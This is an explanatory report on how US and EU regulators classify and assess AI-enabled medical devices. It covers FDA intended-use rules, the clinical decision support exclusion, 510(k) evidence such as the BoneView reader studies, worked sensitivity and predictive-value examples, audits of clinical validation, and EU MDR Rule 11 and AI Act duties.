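# How regulators assess AI medical devices, and what benchmarks of multimodal models can show

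## When is an AI tool a medical device, and who checks it?

An AI-enabled medical device is one that uses a machine-learning model, a program that learns its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, for at least one of its functions. Some are machines, such as a CT scanner that cleans up its images. Many are software that a hospital adds to its network to look for tumours on mammograms, measure the heart on ultrasound or warn a doctor of an irregular heart rhythm. Most countries require an outside body to check the riskier devices before the manufacturer can sell them. In the United States that body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union it is usually a notified body, a private organisation that a member state designates to do these checks.

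Regulators built these checks around products that do one narrow job. General AI models that take in text and pictures and answer in prose can now attempt many such jobs. Their developers usually describe their abilities with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Regulators have not yet settled how much of the existing system applies to these models, or whether a benchmark score can count as evidence that a model is fit for use with patients.

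### Intended use

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, not its technology. Intended use means what the manufacturer says the product is for, who will use it and on whom. US law covers products intended for the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, cure or mitigation of disease. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on which software counts as a device, gives the example of software that analyses an image of the retina to decide whether to let someone into a building, which is not a device. By the same rule, software that searches the same image for diabetic eye disease is a device.

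An algorithm that flags bleeding on a brain scan is clearly a medical device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that distinguishes a stroke caused by bleeding from one caused by a blocked vessel. The algorithm is a device even if a radiologist looks at every scan afterwards.

A tool that summarises a patient's notes for a doctor is usually not a medical device, because the FDA counts patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can fall outside device law. A small change in what the tool does can make it a device. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that condenses a radiologist's written findings into a draft report and adds a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to revise. If the same tool analyses the image itself to produce the findings, the FDA treats it as a device.

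A general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain is hard to classify. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the US definition of a device. But the maker of a general chatbot does not offer it for diagnosis, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. In January, Becker's Hospital Review (2026) had quoted Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, as saying that products "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation, as long as companies did not market them as medical-grade.

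OpenAI's health version of ChatGPT draws on health records that users upload, but OpenAI denies in its marketing that it is a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, argues that such a denial cannot by itself keep the product outside device law. OpenAI still went ahead, launching a dedicated space for medical records in July 2026, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records*. The objection has a legal basis, since US regulations allow the FDA to infer intended use from advertising, design and the circumstances of sale as well as from the label. So far the agency has not used that authority against general chatbots. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices also leaves open which generative functions are devices at all, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *FDA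 Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Oddly, two products can address the same clinical question when only one of them is regulated. A company that sells emergency departments a program that combines ECG findings with blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack is selling a medical device. But a person who types the same findings into a chatbot at home is, for now, using an unregulated product.

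### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that helps a clinician decide what to do. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which, as the FDA explains, removed some of this software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four of these conditions:

- Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as ECG leads.
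- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In 2022, the FDA published its first final guidance on how it interprets these conditions. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that the agency had added limits Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, but it is the best available account of how the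 agency will apply the statute.

The condition on inputs matters most for AI. The FDA treats a picture as a "medical image" if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for one, so a phone snapshot of a mole would count. A developer who offers a multimodal model for reading scans or photographs of patients therefore cannot use the exclusion, however clear the model's explanations are. For measurements, the exclusion depends on how often they are taken. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but software that checks a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes for low blood sugar is analysing a pattern and is therefore a device.

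The FDA distinguishes between options that a clinician weighs and a directive that replaces the clinician's judgement. Under the 2026 text, however, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. This policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

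Urgency matters because of automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. A clinician with minutes to act has no time to check the reasoning. But a product can also lose its exclusion because its reasoning is opaque, even when the decision isn't urgent. The FDA describes a program that reads a patient's record after a mammogram and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has ample time to decide. The FDA still calls it a device because the clinician cannot see which information went in, whether the developer kept the training and validation data apart, or which variables drove the recommendation. Software that uses machine learning can qualify for the exclusion in principle. In practice, this transparency condition will be hard for a large language model to meet, because its developer may not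 be able to trace a given answer to any particular source.

### Risk classes and routes to market

A device's risk determines how much checking it gets. The US sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). To get permission to sell a device, a manufacturer sends the FDA a marketing submission, and nearly all AI-enabled devices have gone through one of three routes. The counts below run to September 2026 and come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

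| Route | Which devices | What the manufacturer has to show | AI-enabled devices so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a comparable device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with nothing comparable on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk (class III) | Safety and effectiveness from its own evidence, usually clinical | 21 |

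Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer compares its new device with an older one, the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA noted in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) that the predicate need not contain any AI. The FDA usually decides within 90 days of its own review time. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, puts the median wait for AI devices cleared in 2025 at 142 days, including the time manufacturers spend answering questions.

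De Novo requests are rare, but each one that succeeds creates a predicate for later products. In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, the first AI system that could diagnose an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. A competitor could then use the 510(k) route. Relying on predicates makes the system quick, and it means most AI-enabled devices reach patients because they resemble a device already on sale. Only premarket approval routinely requires a manufacturer to show that its device is safe and effective without relying on such a comparison.

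The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA for devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer determines the device's class (I, IIa, IIb or III, in rising order of risk), assembles the technical file and declares that the device complies with the law. For class IIa and above, a notified body must examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and issue a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state.

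A notified body must almost always assess diagnostic software, because the regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU AI Act adds further duties for most of these products.

### What is on the market

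The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29. By Mesko's count, 1,230 of them (76%) are in radiology, 154 in cardiology and 76 in neurology. IntuitionLabs found 42 authorisations in all the years to 2015, and 335 in 2025.

Some sources still give lower totals. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted devices up to December 5, 2025. The latest total is higher partly because it includes six more months of decisions and partly because the FDA adds older devices retroactively. Even the latest total is probably too low, because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The agency warns on its list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive.

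None of the 1,614 is a generative AI device, meaning one that uses a generative model to produce its output. A government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any. A few generative AI devices have breakthrough status, which gives them priority review but does not allow them to be sold. One of them, a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, received the status in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

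### From classifier to multimodal model

Radiology leads in large part because conventional models learn from labelled examples, and radiology departments already hold large archives of digital images, each with a written report. To build the brain-scan algorithm, a developer collects thousands of past scans and labels each one as bleeding or no bleeding. The model gives every scan a score between 0 and 1. A training procedure compares the score with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developer then picks a threshold above which the software flags a scan.

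Testing requires scans that were not used to develop the model and a reference standard, the best available answer for each case, such as an expert panel's verdict. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 scans, 100 show bleeding. The algorithm flags 92 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 healthy scans. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it correctly flags, is 92%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, is 95%. About a third of its flags (45 of 137) are still false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan would catch more bleeds but also produce more false alarms.

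This algorithm is a single-task classifier. It accepts one kind of input and chooses from a fixed set of answers, so a tester can mark each answer right or wrong and add up the results.

Testing a large multimodal model is a different problem. Its developer trains it on a large mixture of text and images, largely by having it predict the next fragment of text, and then tunes it to follow instructions. The result is a foundation model, a general model on which other companies can build many products. Given the same brain scan and an open question, it writes a paragraph. The paragraph might mention the bleed but place it on the wrong side of the head, add a fracture that is not there and recommend a sensible next step. Such a mixed answer is hard to score. On a second attempt the wording may change, and sometimes the conclusion too. Users can also ask an endless range of questions.

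A foundation model does not have to be used this way. IntuitionLabs's list of notable 2026 clearances includes a triage product from the company Aidoc that runs on one. If a product only flags urgent scans, a tester can score it much like any other classifier, but free-form answers are harder to score.

### Common ground between countries

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group in which regulators from the US, the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and elsewhere try to bring their requirements closer together. It cannot make law. In January 2025 it published ten principles for developers in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), which are the nearest thing to an international consensus on careful development. The principles grew out of a list that the American, British and Canadian regulators drew up in 2021. *IMDRF publishes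 AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that the forum's 2024 draft was identical to that list.

Developers should first understand the device's intended use and where it fits into clinical work. They should draw on several kinds of expertise throughout the device's life, follow sound software engineering and security practice, and choose a model that suits the available data and the device's purpose.

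Several of the forum's principles concern evidence. The data should represent the intended patients in age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, among other characteristics. Training and test data should be independent, so developers have to consider whether the two sets share patients, sites or methods of acquiring the data. If each set contained a scan of the same person, a model could score well by recognising that person. Riskier devices need more external validation, which means testing on patients from places that supplied no training data. Reference standards should suit the intended use, with their limits documented, and testing should reproduce clinically relevant conditions.

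Under the remaining principles, developers should assess the clinician and the software as a team, including the danger of over-reliance, since a clinician who trusts a good algorithm too much can still make bad decisions. Users should get clear information about performance, limitations and updates. After release, developers should monitor the device in real use and control the risks of retraining it. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) links each principle to steps in a device's life and adds examples of evaluation metrics and labelling elements.

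The ten principles also apply to generative products, but the forum saw two difficulties with these products. A device manufacturer may build on a foundation model whose origins it does not control, which makes it hard to know what the training data contained and harder still to keep test cases out of it. Generative AI may also pose "a more fundamental challenge with respect to demonstrating device ...", and the forum judged that the science of measurement for this was still maturing.

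## What proof of accuracy does the US regulator ask for, and what does it get?

US law sets no minimum sensitivity for a program that looks for fractures or bleeds. On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the evidence required varies by device type. For many moderate-risk device types, the FDA sets special controls, which are binding conditions for every device of that type. On November 30, 2026, it wrote two sets of these controls into federal regulations, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers software that analyses pictures from a swallowed capsule camera, with controls for risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The other covers software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue.

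Beyond special controls, manufacturers work from guidance, and the FDA's broadest guidance on AI is still a draft.

### The draft guidance of January 2025

The FDA issued the draft on January 7, 2025. For fiscal 2026, it put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had moved the final version up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers have worked for almost two years with a text marked "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would not bind them, since they may use any other approach that satisfies the law.

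The draft is still the best public account of what FDA reviewers look for, because the agency based it on its experience reviewing AI-enabled devices. It follows the order of a submission, from the device description through risk assessment, data, model design and validation to monitoring, cybersecurity and a public summary. An appendix contains a fictional 510(k) summary for software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber.

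Much of the draft is about data because, the FDA says, "the model is part of the mechanism of action" in these products, and the data shape the model. A manufacturer should report where and when it collected its data, how large each set is, which patients it left out and how it handled missing values. It can clean its training data freely, but it should process test data only in ways that match real use, because a hospital will not clean its scans before running the software on them.

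For validation, the FDA wants the manufacturer to set the study protocol, the statistical analysis and the criteria for success before the test begins. Developers should not see the test cases while they build the model, or adjust the model in response to the results. A developer who repeatedly tests and adjusts a model on the same cases fits it to those cases, so its score rises even if it gets no better with new patients.

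Some devices also need a precision study, which measures repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same patient again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the operator or the equipment changes. A phone app that assesses moles could do poorly on both if its answer depends on the angle of the camera or the light in the room. A precise device can still be inaccurate, because software can give the same wrong answer every time.

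### One submission, step by step

BoneView is a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Innolitics, a consultancy that compiles information from FDA submissions, lists the tests that supported BoneView's clearance for adults.

The FDA starts with a device's intended use. BoneView's maker offers it as an aid to clinicians, so the FDA wants to know both how accurate the program is on its own and whether clinicians do better with it than without it. For a more autonomous product, the agency would put more weight on the software's own accuracy.

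The manufacturer then compares the new device with the predicate, usually in a table. In the FDA's fictional example, both programs read a standard 12-lead ECG and advise whether the patient needs further tests. The new program accepts recordings from four types of ECG machine instead of two, and is for patients over 22 rather than those 18 and over. The manufacturer argues that these differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

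The manufacturer then needs a reference standard to score the software against. The fictional example uses an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and counts a patient as diseased if the chamber wall is at least 15 millimetres thick. This works well because the scan directly measures what the software has to infer from an electrical signal.

Tests of fracture software often have to rely on expert opinion for the correct answers. The maker of OsteoDetect, a program for wrist fractures, had three US hand surgeons judge the images and took the answer that at least two of them gave as correct, according to Innolitics. If the experts see only the X-ray, they will miss a fracture that doesn't show up on it, and software that also misses it will be scored as correct. The FDA therefore asks how many clinicians judged each case, what information they had, how often they disagreed and how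 the manufacturer handled unclear cases.

The test data must be separate from the training data. BoneView's developer trained the model on 44,649 radiographs and tested it on another 8,918. In the draft, the FDA adds that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and it suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites for clinical validation. OsteoDetect's maker would have fallen short of three sites. According to Innolitics, it used one for its test of 1,000 images and one for its reader study of 200 cases.

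A manufacturer can also make its device look more accurate than it is by leaving out difficult cases, perhaps without meaning to. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app will probably look more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs were good pictures of hard cases. Suppose that 100 people have the disease, and the stricter app rejects 20 of their photographs and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80. Its sensitivity appears to be 95%. If it would have missed all 20 rejected cases, its true sensitivity is 76%. The FDA recommends reporting the number of rejected cases and calculating this worst-case figure.

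BoneView then went through two kinds of accuracy test. In a standalone test, the manufacturer runs the software without a clinician and compares its output with the reference standard. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. BoneView's reader study was "fully crossed", meaning all 24 readers interpreted all 480 cases both ways. The table combines results from two Innolitics summaries, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

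| Who or what read the X-rays | Cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, set to miss fewer fractures | 8,918 radiographs | 92.8% (91.9–93.6) | 81.1% (80.0–82.1) |
| Software alone, set to raise fewer false alarms | 8,918 radiographs | 84.1% (82.9–85.3) | 93.2% (92.5–93.9) |
| 24 clinicians without the software | 480 cases | 64.8% (64.0–65.6) | 90.6% (89.8–91.3) |
| 24 clinicians with the software | 480 cases | 75.2% (74.5–75.9) | 95.6% (95.1–96.0) |

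The clinicians found more fractures with BoneView and also raised fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that the program helps, at least under test conditions. The public summary gives the scores, but Innolitics found no explicit table of acceptance criteria in it, so outsiders can't see what scores BoneView had to reach.

Reader studies matter because a very accurate program may improve clinicians' accuracy only a little. The maker of Rayvolve, another fracture detector, measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. Rayvolve alone scored 0.986 on 2,626 radiographs, according to Innolitics' *Rayvolve*. In the reader study of 186 cases, 24 clinicians scored 0.846 without the software and 0.893 with it. The two sets of cases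 differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the clinicians did not reach the software's apparent accuracy, possibly because they overruled it when it was right.

Even a good reader study differs from ordinary practice. The clinicians look at archived images and know that no patient is waiting for their answer. If the study contains far more fractures than a normal clinic would see, they may also be more likely to report one. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a final guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, has an appendix on the sources of such bias. Nevertheless, the FDA says in the 2025 draft that reader studies typically serve as the main evidence for imaging aids, since they test the tool with the people who will use it.

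### What a 90% score means

A sensitivity of 90% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If software detects 90 of 100 diseased cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%. If researchers repeated the study many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity. One common method, the Wilson interval, gives the two limits as

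$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed share (0.9), *n* is the number of diseased cases (100) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 900 detections in 1,000 diseased cases, the interval shrinks to between 88% and 92%.

This can decide whether a device passes. If a manufacturer has to show that sensitivity is above 85%, the smaller study fails because its results are compatible with a true sensitivity of 83%, while the larger one passes with the same measured sensitivity of 90%. The FDA usually judges a study's main results by their 95% intervals, and it generally doesn't accept a primary analysis that ignores this uncertainty. Only patients with the disease count towards the precision of sensitivity, so if a test on 10,000 patients includes only 100 who have it, the interval is as wide as in the smaller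 study.

The FDA warns that intervals can also be too narrow, which happens when an analysis treats repeated observations of one patient as if they came from different patients. In a reader study, 24 readings of one X-ray all depend on how hard that X-ray is to read. BoneView's intervals for clinicians are less than two percentage points wide, which looks too narrow for 480 cases. The analysis may have given too much weight to the number of readings and too little to the number of patients. A more cautious calculation would probably still show an improvement, because the reported one is large, at about ten points.

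Sensitivity and specificity also leave out what a clinician most wants to know after a positive result, which is how likely it is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

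If a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence, it flags 180 of the 200 patients who have the disease and 80 of the 800 who don't. A positive result is then right 69% of the time (180 of 260). At 2% prevalence, the same device flags 18 of the 20 patients with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it, so a positive result is right only 16% of the time (18 of 116).

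The FDA works through a similar calculation in its fictional submission. The manufacturer tests the Disease X software on 25,000 patients from five health systems and finds a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 55%. The test succeeds if the lower ends of the confidence intervals reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, and both do. At the assumed prevalence of 20%, the software correctly flags 168 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 136.

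The FDA's example does not discuss how the choice of patients could inflate the software's predictive value. The study included only patients who had an echocardiogram within 30 days after their ECG, and doctors order that scan mostly when they already suspect a problem. But the software's stated benefit is screening in places where cardiac imaging may not be available, and the people screened there could be much healthier. If only 2% of them had Disease X, about 9% of the software's positive results would be correct, with roughly ten false alarms for every true case. That is far below the manufacturer's target for predictive value, which the software would have met in the study.

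### What manufacturers have supplied

The FDA doesn't publish full submissions, so outside researchers have to audit the public summaries. Windecker, Baj and colleagues published the most detailed audit of clinical studies, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, in 2025. They examined the public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, and recorded whether each manufacturer reported a clinical performance study and, if so, its design.

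The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not specify either way for the remaining 180 (20%). Even when they reported a study, they often left out basic details. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective (they used existing data), 41 were prospective without randomisation, 12 were randomised, and 259 had no stated design. Only 183 reported sensitivity, so a hospital could find this figure from a clinical study for about one device in five. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer still by age.

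Some of these gaps matter less than others. For example, sensitivity has no obvious meaning for software that removes noise from a CT scan. The label "clinical study" is also ambiguous. Innolitics describes a 2026 submission for a program that marks abnormalities on X-rays as having "No clinical studies conducted", but the same entry lists a standalone test on 6,246 radiographs and two reader studies, of 178 and 225 cases. An auditor could easily count that device as having no clinical evidence, although its maker did much the same kind of testing as BoneView's. Some of the 218 devices in the audit may have been counted this way.

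An older audit shows how much the classification matters. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 device authorisations for *Nature Medicine* in 2024. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that 226 (43%) lacked published clinical validation data, while the researchers counted 148 as prospectively validated and 22 as validated in randomised trials. A few manufacturers had used only "phantom" or computer-generated images, which the researchers did not accept as clinical validation. A year later, Windecker and colleagues reviewed a much longer list but found only 12 randomised studies. The number should not have fallen, so the two teams must have searched or classified differently. Their exact percentages deserve little weight, but both found that a large minority of devices had no public clinical validation and that randomised trials were rare.

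In 2026, Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues examined whether anyone had measured what happened to patients. Of 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered trial. The main result in 28 of those trials was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health, and only three trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the registered trials.

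These figures probably understate the amount of research. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, and a trial that a hospital started after clearance might not be linked there. Retrospective reader studies like BoneView's are also often missing from trial registries. But trials with patient outcomes would still be uncommon unless the true number were many times higher than the count.

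*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) examined 903 authorised devices and found that recalls were more likely for those with missing information about clinical studies. This association does not show that a better study would have prevented a recall.

### Does substantial equivalence spread thin evidence?

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame much of the gap on the 510(k) route. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by comparing it with a predicate that never had a strong clinical study, and the new device can then serve as the predicate for another. Windecker and colleagues add that FDA rules do not stop a manufacturer from using a predicate whose maker has voluntarily recalled it. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the route also does not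 require prospective testing in people. New drugs, by contrast, usually need large randomised trials.

We can check this criticism against the submissions for fracture detectors. After BoneView was cleared for adults, its maker applied to extend the clearance to children. According to Innolitics, it ran no new clinical study and relied on the reader study from the earlier submission, in which the youngest patient was 21. It also ran the software on 2,000 X-rays of children and adolescents. The summary describes the results as comparable to those in adults. However, Innolitics reports that at the setting that raises fewer false alarms, sensitivity was 79.2% in children and 84.1% in adults. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.1 to 7.9 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was about three points higher in children.

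The FDA cleared the extended version as "substantially equivalent". Rayvolve's maker took a similar path. Its later submission for patients aged two and over reused the study of 24 readers and 186 cases and added a standalone test on 3,016 children's X-rays, according to Innolitics's summary.

The critics are partly right. Both companies supplied a sizeable new test of the software itself, but they reused evidence from earlier submissions that clinicians perform better with the tool. That leaves a gap, because children's X-rays are different to read. Growth plates, the areas of soft cartilage near the ends of growing bones, can look like fractures to an inexperienced doctor. The software might help such a doctor more with children's X-rays than with adults', or it might mislead them more often, and a test of the software alone can't show which.

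These are also fairly mild cases, since each company was extending its own product. A manufacturer that chooses a competitor's device as its predicate may know little about it beyond the public summary. The FDA's fictional submission shows how weak the resulting comparison can be. Its table gives the new software a sensitivity of 87% and the predicate 82%, but the 87% comes from data used during development. In the independent study, the new software scored 84%. The summary also describes no test of the two programs on the same patients, although elsewhere in the draft the FDA calls for a comparator that can be tested on the same data. The remaining two-point advantage might therefore be due to differences between the two groups of patients.

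*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of software that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance establishes a product's equivalence to a predicate, but not that current products give comparable measurements or that patients benefit. These limits matter to hospitals choosing between products.

Defenders of lighter requirements argue that many AI devices are low-risk aids that don't need clinical trials. FDA practice partly reflects this. Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025), based on 26 recent clearances, found that the expected tests vary with the type of product. For tools that measure, outline or enhance images without making a diagnosis, manufacturers supply software checks, technical performance tests and, for some products, a clinical evaluation.

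It seems sensible not to require a trial with patient outcomes for a tool such as a program that outlines the heart on a scan to save a doctor from drawing it by hand. The manufacturer can compare the program's outlines with those of experts. A common measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. A trial that measured heart attacks would need a great many patients, and its result would depend mostly on the treatment they received after the scan.

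Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Institute, a US think tank, argues more broadly for restraint. Coleman accepts that many authorised devices lack robust clinical evaluation and that their accuracy is therefore uncertain, but warns against a response that slows the field or imposes "an ineffective remedy". That risk is real, because requiring randomised trials for every device would put money into testing outlining tools when it might do more good testing stroke or cancer software.

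The low-risk argument gets weaker as a tool comes closer to making the diagnosis. Software that wrongly suggests a scan shows no stroke can delay urgent treatment unless a doctor notices the mistake. Low risk also doesn't justify leaving results out of the public summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that missing publications do not prove that the FDA's oversight was deficient, since the agency has information that outsiders can't see. But a hospital can't use confidential evidence to choose a product, and a manufacturer that has already run a standalone test could publish the results with little extra work.

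For imaging aids, a reader study in the patients the device is meant for is a reasonable minimum. Such a study costs far less than a trial that measures patient outcomes, and the FDA already usually treats it as the main evidence. BoneView met that minimum for adults but not for children.

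## What does European law require, and from when?

A company that sells a fracture detector in Europe must comply with medical device law, as in the United States, and will later have to comply with a second law, the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021, and a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its main duties for medical devices start on August 2, 2028. Until then, notified bodies certify AI-enabled devices under device law alone. The European Parliament is considering a proposal that would remove most of the AI Act's duties for devices.

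### Rule 11

The MDR uses 22 rules to sort devices into its four classes. Rule 11 covers software. It puts diagnostic software in class IIa, IIb or III, depending on the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that monitors processes in the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs and a change in them could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

Read literally, the rule would put much diagnostic software in class III, since a wrong diagnosis of almost any serious illness could lead to death. In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of experts from the national authorities, published guidance that makes the rule more workable by considering both how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the decision.

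| Role of the software's output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses or determines treatment | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives the next clinical step, as in triage | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs the clinician | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An algorithm that diagnoses bleeding on brain scans to guide treatment of acute stroke is in class III. If it only moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list, the table points to class IIb. As in the US, a manufacturer can face less checking by claiming that its product does less.

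The lowest class in the table is IIa, so every product it covers needs a notified body. Class I covers what remains, such as an app that calculates a user's fertile days. The companion regulation on laboratory tests has its own classes, A to D, and requires a notified body for B to D.

### Clinical evaluation and the notified body's review

The MDR sets no minimum sensitivity either. It requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer plans what clinical data it needs, collects and assesses them, and justifies their sufficiency for the device's intended use. The evaluation must continue while the device is on sale.

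For software, MDCG guidance from 2020 divides the evidence into three parts. The manufacturer first shows that the output has an accepted link with the patient's condition, which is easy to show for a visible bone fracture. It then shows that the software produces this output accurately and reliably, for example with a standalone test. Finally, it shows that the output is useful for the intended patients when the intended users work with it, which a reader study can help to show. The parallel regulation for laboratory tests requires a performance evaluation with a similar structure.

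A manufacturer can also rely on clinical data from an equivalent device. This resembles the 510(k) route but is harder to use. The two devices must be so similar, including in their algorithms, that no clinically significant difference in safety or performance would be expected. The manufacturer also needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which a competitor has little reason to provide. For class III devices, the manufacturer must normally run its own clinical investigation (a study in people).

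The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, which covers its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. It examines the technical file for every class III device, including the clinical evaluation, but may examine only a sample of the files for most class IIa and IIb devices. A company with several similar class IIa imaging tools might therefore sell one whose file the notified body has not yet read. Certificates last at most five years. The notified body audits the company at least once a year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

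Outsiders can see less of this evidence in Europe than in the US. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. The audits of FDA summaries found many gaps, but nobody could audit European class IIa software the same way, because its manufacturers do not have to publish summaries.

### What the AI Act adds

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, which include the two device regulations. That product must also need a third party's assessment before sale. Because Rule 11 requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, the law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are automatically high-risk.

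The label therefore covers both a class IIa program that measures bones and a class III program that diagnoses strokes. It usually does not cover class I software. It also generally does not cover software that a hospital develops for its own patients, because device law lets hospitals do this without a notified body under certain conditions.

Seven articles set out what a high-risk system has to satisfy:

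| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10, data governance | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine them for bias |
| 11, technical documentation | Prepare a file that shows compliance before the system goes on sale |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
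| 13, transparency | Give users instructions that let them interpret the output properly |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise and override it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it |

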